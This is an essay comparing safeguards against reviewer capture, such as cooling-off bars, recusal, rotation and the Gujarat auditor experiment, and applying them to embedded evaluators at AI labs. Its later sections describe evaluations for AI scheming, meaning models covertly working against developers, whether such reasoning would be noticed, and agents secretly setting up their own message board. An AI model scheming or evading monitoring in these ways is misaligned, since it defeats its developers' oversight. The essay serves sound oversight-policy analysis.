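The main American law on former officials dates from 1962, and Congress revised it in 1978 and 1989. As Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) explain in *Closing the Revolving Door*, it restricts contact more than employment. For a year after leaving, a senior official may not contact his old agency on anyone else's behalf to seek official action. A senior lawyer who leaves the Securities and Exchange Commission for a defence firm can't write to the commission or meet its staff for a client during that year, but she can advise a colleague who does. A violation can bring a year in prison, or five years if it was wilful.

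Congress went further for bank examiners after a scandal at Riggs, a Washington bank that held accounts for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2004) reports that Riggs hid the accounts for two years from its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Riggs closed them only after a targeted examination in 2002, and the OCC took no enforcement action at that point. According to the report, the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs told the staff who had investigated the accounts in July 2002 to keep their memorandum and working papers out of the agency's electronic files. About a month later, he accepted a job at the bank.

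The examiner, R. Ashley Lee, had led the OCC's work at Riggs since 1998 and moved to the bank within weeks of retiring from the agency in October 2002, according to Fox News' *Senators Probe Bank's Role in Pinochet Scandal*. He had agreed to work for the troubled bank before he left the agency. He testified that he didn't remember giving the instruction about the files, but two other examiners said that he had given it, according to Probe International (2004). Riggs put him on paid leave during a Justice Department investigation.

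In December 2004 Congress included a one-year employment bar for senior bank examiners in a law on intelligence reform. The bar took effect a year later, and the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) sets out the final rules. Unlike the 1962 law, the bar forbids the job itself. It applies to anyone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency. For a year after leaving, they may not take pay from the bank, or from a company that controls it, as an employee, officer, director or consultant.

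The rule has several gaps. The examiners under him can go to work for the bank immediately. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counts a person as a consultant only if he works directly on the bank's matters, so a former examiner can join a consulting firm that serves the bank as long as he doesn't work directly on those matters. The head of the agency can also waive the bar in writing for a particular person.

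Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an audit firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on its audit for the firm in the year before the current audit began. The resulting wait depends on the audit calendar and can last nearly two years. The SEC exempts most people who spent ten hours or less on the audit. The rule would not have stopped Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, who had worked on the Enron audit at Arthur Andersen but joined the company about ten years before it collapsed.

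In France, an official's move into private business is called *pantouflage*, and the penal code makes some of these moves a criminal offence for three years after the official leaves his post.

| Rule | Who must wait | How long | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examiners | The senior examiner of a bank, before working for it | 1 year | Fine of up to $250,000, removal and a ban from banking of up to 5 years, or both |
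| Sarbanes-Oxley | Members of the audit team, before taking a top financial post at the client | A year before the current audit began | The audit firm can't audit the company |
| French penal code | Officials who supervised a company, made contracts with it or advised on decisions about it | 3 years | Up to 3 years in prison and a fine of €200,000, or more if the gain was larger |

The penalties fall on different parties, which probably affects how well each rule works. When a bank hires its examiner too early, the risk falls mainly on the examiner. A company that hires one of its auditors too early loses its audit firm, perhaps in the middle of the year, so its lawyers have good reason to check the dates.

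### What a bar does to an offer

Suppose an examiner earns 100 a year and hopes for a job at the bank that would pay him 250 a year until he retires in ten years. He would earn 1,500 more in total by moving than by staying. If the bank holds the job open and he earns 100 elsewhere while he waits, a one-year bar costs him 150. He still stands to gain 1,350, so he keeps nine tenths of his original financial incentive to please the bank.

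If there is an even chance that the bank will hire somebody else during the cooling-off period, the prospect of the job is worth only 675, less than half of what it was. A short cooling-off period therefore works mainly by making the job less certain, and it will have little effect if the employer is willing to wait. The rule for examiners forbids an examiner to accept pay from the bank during the year, but he can still hope that the bank will hire him afterward.

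A longer bar also makes the reviewer less useful to a host that wants him for his contacts. In *From Politician to Lobbyist*, published by Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, the economist Silvia Vannutelli says that the value of connections usually decays over time. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) studied the careers of about 420,000 senior people in business and found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former official who had left an agency within the previous two years. If that advantage comes from fresh knowledge, a one-year bar would leave much of it intact.

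The same bar makes the reviewing job less attractive to everyone, including people who would never have gone easy on a host. If the examiner in the example spends five years at the agency, the agency would have to raise his pay from 100 to 130 a year to make up for the 150 he loses afterwards. If he can't find other work while he waits, he loses 250, and the agency would have to pay him 150 a year. Few public agencies can raise salaries by that much, so most will have fewer applicants to choose from.

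A cooling-off period may also delay benefits to the hiring firm's customers. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms became less risky in the quarter after they hired a former regulator, particularly one from an agency that monitors risk directly. The hire may not have caused the change, because a firm that has decided to be more careful may hire a regulator as part of that decision. But if it did, a one-year cooling-off period would leave the firm running more risk during that year.

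A cooling-off period also does nothing to remove a reviewer's sympathy with the host. The Los Angeles Times' *Bank, Big Oil Tied to African Payments* reports that the OCC admitted it had been "too willing to believe" Riggs when the bank promised to improve. That was the agency's failing, and most of its staff never went to work for Riggs. A bar could even give sympathy more time to grow, because reviewers may stay longer if the rewards of leaving are delayed. Vannutelli and her colleagues found that state legislators were less likely to leave office once a revolving-door law applied to them. They also found that fewer new candidates ran and more elections were uncontested.

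### State utility commissioners

American states regulate electricity prices through commissions, whose members often have the chance to work for a utility afterwards. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, asked whether laws restricting such moves lowered electricity prices. States passed these laws in different years, so Law and Long used data from 1960 to 1996 to compare price changes in states that had just adopted one with changes in states that had not. The laws covered state employees in general and rarely mentioned utility commissioners, so states are unlikely to have passed them because of electricity prices.

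On average, the laws had no statistically significant effect on prices for homes, shops or factories. When Law and Long estimated each year separately, they found that industrial prices were 5 to 9 per cent lower in the first four years after a law passed. After that the effect disappeared.

Even the temporary effect may be smaller than it looks. Industrial prices in these states were already about 4 per cent below the comparison level in the year before the law, though that gap was not statistically significant. Measured from that year, the fall was between 1 and 5 percentage points. Two of the four yearly estimates were also only weakly significant.

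Law and Long suggested that utilities' profit margins are small, so commissioners eventually have to let them pass on higher costs. The utilities may also have influenced commissioners in other ways, such as through campaign contributions or more lobbying. Their explanation for why only factories benefited is more troubling for supporters of these laws. Large industrial customers are well organised, and the laws may not have stopped them from hiring former commissioners. If so, restricting utilities from hiring former commissioners made industrial customers more influential.

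Law and Long then followed commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005, and found details for 97 of the 129. About two thirds came from states with some kind of revolving-door law, but only 11 per cent had faced a ban on working for the utilities they regulated, so Law and Long looked instead at a rule that stopped former commissioners from working on their old cases. Commissioners under that rule served about 3.2 years less than others, against an average of 6.6 years, and were about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job.

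The restriction on old cases could explain the shorter service, because every extra year in office adds to the cases a commissioner can't work on later. But the comparison covers few people and takes little account of how the states differed. A state that passes strict ethics laws might also have more political turnover, for example. Law and Long's earlier study, *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011), also found that commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise. Shorter service gives a commissioner less time to grow close to the utilities, so the laws may have worked as an unintended term limit and caused the same loss of knowledge.

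### Federal staff who stay below the threshold

The one-year ban on contacting a former agency applies only to federal employees whose basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz and colleagues realised that employees could keep their private-sector prospects open by earning slightly less. They obtained nearly 22 million yearly pay records for 2004 to 2021 through freedom of information requests and looked for a cluster of people just below the threshold.

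They counted staff in salary bands of $1,000 and fitted a smooth curve to the numbers well above and well below the threshold. The curve shows roughly how many people would earn each salary if the threshold had no effect. Where staff avoid the ban, there are more people than the curve predicts just below the threshold and fewer just above it. The width of the gap above the threshold shows how much pay staff are willing to give up, and the share of people missing from it shows how many respond to the ban.

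Kalmenovitz and colleagues found such a cluster in 33 agencies, including the main financial regulators. About 49 per cent of the staff in the affected pay range responded to the threshold, and they gave up about $6,400 a year. The study reports this as 7.4 per cent of pay, based on the average federal salary, but people near the threshold earn about twice that, so their loss is closer to 4 per cent.

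Their model links that sacrifice to the cost of the ban:

share of pay given up = *λθτ* ÷ (*r* − *μ*)

*λ* is the yearly chance of a private offer, *θ* is how attractive the private job is compared with the government one, and *τ* is the share of the private job's value that the ban destroys. The discount rate is *r* and the growth rate of pay is *μ*. Suppose an official has a one in ten chance of an offer each year, the private job is worth one and a half times his present one, and *r* − *μ* is 5 per cent. If he gives up 4 per cent of his pay, *τ* is about 1.3 per cent, or roughly three months of private pay. That loss is plausible for a ban that lets him start the new job at once and advise from behind the scenes.

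Staff could cluster below the pay threshold for reasons other than the ban, but the SEC provides a good check. Its employees were exempt until 2013, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues found significant clustering there only after the exemption ended. An early version of the study, summarised in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), also showed that staff stayed below the threshold by being promoted less often and getting smaller raises. Promotions near the threshold were almost 6 percentage points less common.

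Staff who clustered below the pay threshold had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues earlier in their careers, so the ban gave some of the best people a reason to refuse senior posts. These staff were also more likely to leave, and to become lobbyists when they did. The threshold thus let the people most interested in changing sides avoid the ban, while people who had never thought of leaving had no reason to stay below it.

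After the ban took effect at the SEC, lawyers above the threshold brought more enforcement actions. This is some of the best evidence that a cooling-off period can make reviewers stricter, and it counts against the idea that SEC lawyers are aggressive in order to impress future employers. But lawyers who cared most about private work had reason to stay below the threshold, so some of the difference may come from who chose to cross it.

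Using their model, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that a two-year ban would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of staff by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing the ban would increase leniency by 1.7 per cent and recruitment by 0.2 per cent. These effects are small, partly because staff can avoid the threshold and partly because only 2.2 per cent of employees earn enough to be above it. In another draft of the study, doubling the length of the ban reduced the distortion by 2.7 per cent, and 32 per cent of staff responded instead of 49 per cent. The direction of the effects is the same in each version, but their size is too uncertain to guide a choice between a one-year and a two-year ban.

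Congressional aides who earn at least 75 per cent of a member's salary have been barred since 2007 from lobbying their former employers for a year after they leave. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* examined the pay of all congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 and found that their salaries, too, clustered below the threshold.

The bar on bank examiners is harder to avoid because it depends on duties instead of pay. An examiner could escape it by giving up the senior role more than ten months before leaving the agency, but he would then spend those months away from the bank, which is most of what the rule was meant to achieve.

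The time former officials wait before joining a firm also varies by agency, which is one reason *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues against a single rule for everyone. A one-year bar has no effect where people already wait longer than a year.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) suggested making the ban on joining a firm depend on what the regulator had reported. In their model, a firm may prefer to reward lenient regulators with jobs instead of bribes, because jobs are visible and show later regulators that leniency is rewarded. Allowing a move only after certain reports is usually more efficient than a blanket ban. For example, an agency might let an examiner join a bank he had criticised but not one he had cleared. But an honest examiner who found nothing wrong would then lose a possible job,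 which gives him a reason to find something.

### Disclosure and recusal

A reviewer can also disclose his connection with the host or withdraw from the matter (recusal). American criminal law requires federal officials to withdraw from matters that affect an organisation with which they are negotiating a job. Both remedies cost less than a bar because neither reduces the reviewer's future pay.

Recusal works for conflicts of interest that have a clear beginning. An examiner who starts job talks with a bank in August can hand its file to a colleague. But if he softened a report in May because he hoped the bank would call, he had nothing to withdraw from at the time. The patent examiners who favoured law firms near their future employers had similar hopes, though many of those firms never hired them. Neither disclosure nor recusal would have caught this, because there were no talks to report.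 Barring examiners from joining any firm whose applications they had recently judged would weaken the incentive to favour those firms, but in a specialised field it could leave them with almost nowhere to work.

Recusal requires someone else to take over the work. This is easy in a patent office with thousands of examiners, but a resident examiner who withdraws from his only bank has in effect left his post. If he leads the team, his subordinates will take over the file knowing where their former boss is going. A bar on reviewing a former employer is a recusal for a fixed period, and it causes the same difficulty in a small organisation.

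Disclosure can cover connections that no rule mentions, such as an old consulting contract or a brother on the host's staff. It also lets a knowledgeable reviewer keep working. But readers then have to decide how much to discount what he wrote. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers earned more when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate.

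The experimenters knew the value of the coins in the jar, but the reader of a safety or audit report usually can't find out how far a conflict of interest has shifted its conclusion. Disclosure is even weaker when the report is confidential, as a bank examination is, because only the reviewer's superiors see the warning. But they can do more with it than the public could, since they can read the whole file and reassign the case.

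## Safeguards that leave experienced reviewers in place

When a superior gives a compromised reviewer's case to a colleague, the organisation loses what that reviewer knew about the host. Rotation, term limits and cooling-off periods have the same drawback because they also move people. Some organisations instead try to keep experienced reviewers in place and limit how far their sympathies can affect the verdict.

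### Letting residents gather evidence and others judge it

A resident reviewer is good at collecting evidence because he is on site and the host's staff talk to him. His agency can send that evidence to people with no tie to the host and let them decide what it means and settle the rating. Diplomacy already works roughly like this, since embassies report and the government at home decides.

The OCC, which supervises American national banks, took a step in this direction in 2013. Critics had accused it of missing huge trading losses at JPMorgan and money laundering at HSBC, according to FedFin's *OCC to Rotate On-Site Examiners at Biggest U.S. Banks*. The OCC invited current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, led by a former International Monetary Fund official, to examine how it oversaw larger banks, and OCC (2013) is their report.

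The OCC already moved the examiner in charge of each large bank every five years, but many of the staff below him stayed with one bank for much longer, often in offices inside it. The visitors thought that these examiners might grow stale and too familiar with the bank's middle managers. They also worried that an examiner who has seen only one bank's controls for years has nothing to compare them with and may assume that they are adequate. Having an office in the bank made it easier to talk to the bank's staff and harder to talk to OCC colleagues at other banks. The visitors advised the OCC to move most resident examiners into its own shared offices and keep far fewer on site.

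They acknowledged that resident examiners had easier access to a bank's managers and information systems. The banks also liked the close contact, which could mean either that the examiners were useful or that they were easy to deal with.

The visitors also looked at the influence of the OCC's lead experts, specialists who compared risks across many banks. In the large-bank division, these experts had no clear way to influence the plans for supervising a bank or to escalate a disagreement with the examiner in charge. The visitors' own agencies kept more of their specialists in central teams. At one of them, the specialists spent more than 30 per cent of their review time at large banks comparing banks with one another.

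OCC (2014) describes the agency's decision to increase the number of lead experts and their risk specialists from 21 to 100, partly by taking examiners out of the banks, and to set up a committee to guide supervision and resolve disagreements. The number of examiners working on each bank would stay the same. Those who remained on site would keep unrestricted access to the bank's systems and daily contact with its managers. At the time, about 130 of the 580 large-bank examiners worked in shared OCC offices, according to American Banker's *OCC Plans to Rotate Resident Examiners at Large Banks*.

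In 2016 the OCC invited a review team back to check its progress. OCC (2016) reports that most examiners who worked on a single large bank were still in that bank's offices. The share of staff in OCC offices had grown considerably, but mainly because the agency had more lead experts. These experts now helped to plan each bank's supervision but still had no formal part in setting its rating, which the OCC left largely to the people closest to the bank.

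The review team believed that the OCC's supervision had become more effective since 2013. It based this view on a week of meetings and the agency's documents, and did not test whether ratings had become better at predicting trouble. Three of its five members had also been on the first team, so they were judging the results of their own advice.

Moving examiners out of the banks was slow partly for practical reasons. The review team said off-site examiners would need secure rooms at the bank for visits, video links, and secure remote access to the bank's data. Without these, an examiner in a shared office would know less about the bank than a resident examiner and would have to ask its staff for more information.

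Even a complete separation would correct only some of a resident's bias. Suppose a resident examiner notices 16 serious weaknesses at a bank but, because he has grown fond of the managers, describes four of the weaknesses as minor and leaves out another four. Impartial colleagues at headquarters can reclassify the first four as serious if he has described them in enough detail, but they can do nothing about the four he left out. The resident also depends on the bank's staff for information as much as before, though he can now truthfully tell them that somebody else decides the rating. That might keep his relations with them friendly, or it might make them more guarded.

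People at headquarters can be biased too. The CIA's analysts were thousands of miles from the Shah and still overrated him. OCC staff told the visitors in 2013 that some examiners hesitated to lower a bank's rating from 2 to 3 because the law automatically restricted banks rated 3. They called banks on the border "dirty 2s". This reluctance came from the consequences of the rating, not from friendship with the bank, so a committee in Washington might well have shared it.

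### Changing who picks and pays the reviewer

Separating the two jobs helps little if the host can dismiss everyone involved. Since 1996, the High Court in the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

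The court had tried to keep these auditors honest. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could decertify any that cheated. But plants and auditors told researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

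Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to file this kind of audit. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a reformed system with four parts:

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
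|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays, on average about 24,000 rupees | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat 20 per cent of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the rest |

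The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's readings. Near the end of the experiment, they also repeated readings at a sample of ordinary plants, without warning the auditors.

These repeat readings showed that the ordinary audits understated pollution. Auditors reported 93 per cent of ordinary plants as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The three-year limit on keeping an auditor had not prevented this, because a plant could replace one agreeable auditor with another.

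The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 readings in 100. But 39 per cent of particle readings in the reformed audits still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges'. About six months after the last audit, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed audits than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had cut it most. These plants had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

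A switch to better auditors can't explain the improvement. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year (15 of the 34 firms in the second year), and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported higher pollution at the reformed plants. This also shows that the reform treated capture by money rather than a sincere belief that the plants were clean, because a firm that reports truthfully at one plant and understates pollution at another in the same season knows the difference.

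Duflo and colleagues could not tell which part of the reform produced the result, because every reformed plant received all the parts together. They argued that the parts depended on one another. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business and weaken the effect of the checks. An auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory's charges would be tempted to invent readings, whoever had appointed him. The researchers found some evidence that the second-year bonuses helped on their own, but it came from comparisons outside the experiment's random design.

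Testing each of the four parts separately would have required 16 groups, one for every combination, with about 30 plants in each, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, attributes the difference in Gujarat to whether the factory had selected and paid the auditor. A reformer who acted on that explanation and left out the repeat measurements might achieve much less than Gujarat did.

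The trial provides little evidence about cognitive capture, because its auditors spent about three days a year at a plant. A reviewer who spends months with a host may come to share its outlook regardless of who pays them. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because a second person can measure the same chimney. Nobody can check as directly whether a bank is well managed.

Some AI labs are paying evaluators in the way the Gujarat reform abolished. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, which evaluators who follow AEF-1's conflict rules would have to disclose. Anthropic was also discussing pilot projects with non-profit organisations that would use their own money, though Anthropic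 would still decide which of them to invite.

### Using several reviewers and publishing their disagreements

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want every leading AI company to embed several evaluation organisations and encourage them to report how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's own staff.

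A second reviewer makes a bias easier to see. Cornaggia and colleagues needed another agency's ratings of the same companies to show that credit analysts favoured their future employers. Publishing the reviewers' differences also gives them less reason to settle on a mild version that everyone can sign, as Beim's interviews suggested reviewers at the New York Fed had done.

Extra reviewers help less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose a lab has 100 faults and each of three reviewers misses 30 of them. If their misses are unrelated, all three will overlook only about 3 faults. But if they had the same training, there may be 20 faults in a place where none of them thinks to look. If each also misses another 10 at random, each still misses 30, but together they now overlook about 20. Readers may also be reassured that all three reviewers agree about that place.

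The evaluators also have to study the same thing for their findings to be compared. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their roles. Apollo Research would look for models that covertly work against their developers. Goodfire would analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR would assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind, and Transluce would look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Apollo and METR might overlap a little, but otherwise each subject has one reviewer, so the public will have few chances to compare one organisation's findings with another's. Dividing the work covers more subjects and is a reasonable use of scarce experts, but it doesn't guard against any one of them being too lenient.

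When a lab can drop one of several evaluators, each has a reason not to be the harshest. The signatories seem to have foreseen this. They ask for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to a company's board, which would give a dissenting evaluator somewhere to take an objection, as the OCC's new committee was meant to do for its lead experts.

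The letter leaves the choice of evaluators to the companies. A lab could invite several organisations that share its views, and their disagreements would be sincere but small. This safeguard is therefore weakest against the shared professional outlook that Kwak described, unless someone deliberately includes reviewers from outside the field.

### Fixing the questions and the evidence in advance

Reviewers can guard against some of their own later sympathies by deciding beforehand what would change their minds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising embedded work this way. Apollo tests AI models for scheming, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they didn't intend. Its evaluators would take the developer's safety claims one at a time, try to verify or falsify each, and publish the result.

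Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which followed a day later, lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
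4. If the model reasoned about doing it, somebody would notice.

Apollo chose these questions before anyone from the organisation worked inside a lab, so an evaluator who later grows fond of the lab's staff can't quietly substitute easier questions. Fixed questions also hinder the gradual slide that Moore and colleagues imagined, because the auditor would have to compare each practice with the written standard rather than with what he approved a year earlier.

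Some of the claims are better than others at exposing a lenient reviewer. The third is the best, because a single clear attempt would refute it. The second depends on what counts as a strong test, and a reviewer who wants to be kind can decide that after he has seen the results. Writing down in advance which tests he will run and what rate of bad behaviour would count as failure would remove most of that freedom.

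American analysts of Iran assumed that the Shah would use force if matters became serious. If one of them had written down in January 1978 what would count as serious, the Shah's continued restraint would have forced that analyst to reconsider by the autumn.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how settling the questions with the host limits what reviewers can confirm. Six Apollo researchers were to spend four months at the company. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, their access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and particular periods. OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If Apollo found an attempt at subversion in the records it saw, it could refute the claim that no model ever attempted it, but it couldn't confirm the claim for periods outside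 the agreement.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of the publication rules. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. These terms protect Apollo's conclusions fairly well, but they remove part of the benefit of embedding evaluators, because informal remarks from employees are less useful if the evaluator has to ask the company to confirm them.

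A reviewer who asks only fixed questions can also miss what nobody expected. Before July 2026, few evaluators would have thought to ask whether a thousand supposedly isolated agents had set up their own message board. Evaluators need some time without set questions, but their sympathies will again affect where they look.

### A second judgement by a newcomer

Written expectations are most useful when somebody else later judges the same evidence. Suppose an examiner, before moving into a bank, writes that he will call its property lending badly controlled if more than 3 of 25 sampled loans lack a recent valuation of the building. A year later, 6 of the 25 lack one, but he rates the controls as adequate because the head of lending has promised him that the valuations are coming.

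He may be right to trust her. But he has to explain in his note why he changed his standard, and that explanation can be checked in three months by seeing whether the valuations have arrived. His agency also gives the file to a newcomer who has never worked on the bank, without showing her his rating. The newcomer finds six missing valuations and calls the controls inadequate.

One disagreement proves little, so the agency has her judge 40 of his decisions from that year in the same way. They disagree on 12, and he was more lenient toward the bank in 10 of those. If he had no lean and each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, he would be the more lenient one in at least 10 of the 12 only about one time in fifty.

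The experienced examiner's leniency might still come from knowledge. He knows which managers keep their promises, and the second examiner doesn't. The agency can test this by asking him to write down his reasons in all 12 cases where they disagreed, then letting her reconsider. Suppose she accepts his reasons in 4 of the 10 cases where he was kinder and in neither of the others. That leaves 6 kind decisions against 2 harsh ones, and an unbiased examiner would lean at least that far toward kindness about one time in seven. The agency would have no grounds to accuse him of anything, but it would have six decisions worth a closer look and a written record of what only he had known about the bank. If it had run the same comparison in his first month, it could also see whether his leniency had grown.

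At half a day for each decision, the newcomer's work would take 20 days, about a tenth of a working year. That is much less than the two years of learning the agency would lose by replacing an experienced bank examiner. The agency could reduce the work further by having the newcomer judge only a random sample of decisions, as the researchers did with the readings in Gujarat. An examiner who doesn't know which decisions will be checked has reason to be careful with all of them, even when he hopes for a job at the bank. The agency could also try reminding him of his professional identity shortly before he makes decisions, which helped in Bauer's experiments.

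The second judge has to be a newcomer each time. If the same colleague checks the examiner every year, she will get to know the bank through his files and may not want to embarrass him. The examiner should not choose the second judge, and some second judges should come from another profession so that they don't all share his assumptions.

She also sees only what he put in the file. The engineering colleges in Gujarat went back to the factories and took their own samples, so they could catch an auditor who had invented a reading. A newcomer who only reads the file can't discover a loan that the examiner never asked to see. To find such loans, the agency would have to send her into the bank for a few days and let her choose which loans to review. The bank's staff would be meeting her for the first time.

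## What each remedy would cost reviewers of AI labs

Bank supervisors have a legal right of entry and enough examiners to send a newcomer into a bank, but organisations that evaluate AI labs have no such right and few people to spare. At the end of September 2026, six AI companies promised outside review in a White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* later reported that no law required such reviews or specified how extensive they should be, and that the EU's AI Act only recommends them. An evaluator's organisation and the lab must therefore agree between themselves how long he stays and any rule about his next job.

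### The arrangements in December 2026

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR was the first to reach the highest level, which Anthropic announced on 15 October.

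Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (whether an AI model does what its developers intend). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval and that Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators permanently station inspectors in the largest banks, so it probably expects the team to stay for some time.

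METR's separate 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data ended in late October, so it overlapped with the other project for a week or two. Its researchers gave the company a report of about 100 pages before redactions. METR took no payment for the study beyond access and computing tokens, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Faculty, Accenture's AI business, works on different terms, because Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. According to Reuters, Anthropic said in September that details of what evaluators could see and how they would report were still being worked out.

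OpenAI announced its four outside assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and Transluce have each stated how long they will stay, and both stays are short, as was METR's data study at Anthropic:

| Reviewer and host | Length | What reviewers can see | What the host supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (data study) | 11 weeks, from mid-August | Internal data, staff interviews, the private version of a risk report | Access and tokens |
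| Apollo at OpenAI | 4 months, 6 people | Selected models, training records, monitoring data, approved staff | Computing and staff support |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks, from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts of earlier runs | Computing, devices and workspace |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment for the work. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Transluce can test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it can't publish results about such models. It will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and tell the public which requests for access OpenAI declined. The two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

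METR sets its own priorities within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful actions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz thought that Goodfire's analysis, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, looked much like contract work. He also relays The Information's report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

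In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the assessors say they don't have it. Transluce says so in its announcement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

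### How long an evaluator should stay

Rotation and term limits cost learning time, so their price depends on how fast an evaluator learns a lab and how fast he grows too close to it. Nobody has measured either speed at an AI lab. A formula with assumed numbers can at least show which of the two matters more:

usefulness in month *t* = (1 − e^(−*t*/*L*)) × e^(−*t*/*D*)

The first bracket is the share of what an evaluator could know about the lab that he has learned. It reaches about 63 per cent after *L* months, the learning time. The other term is the share of his independent judgement that remains as he grows familiar with the lab. It falls to 37 per cent after *D* months, the drift time. An evaluator who knew everything he could about the lab and had lost no independence would score 1.

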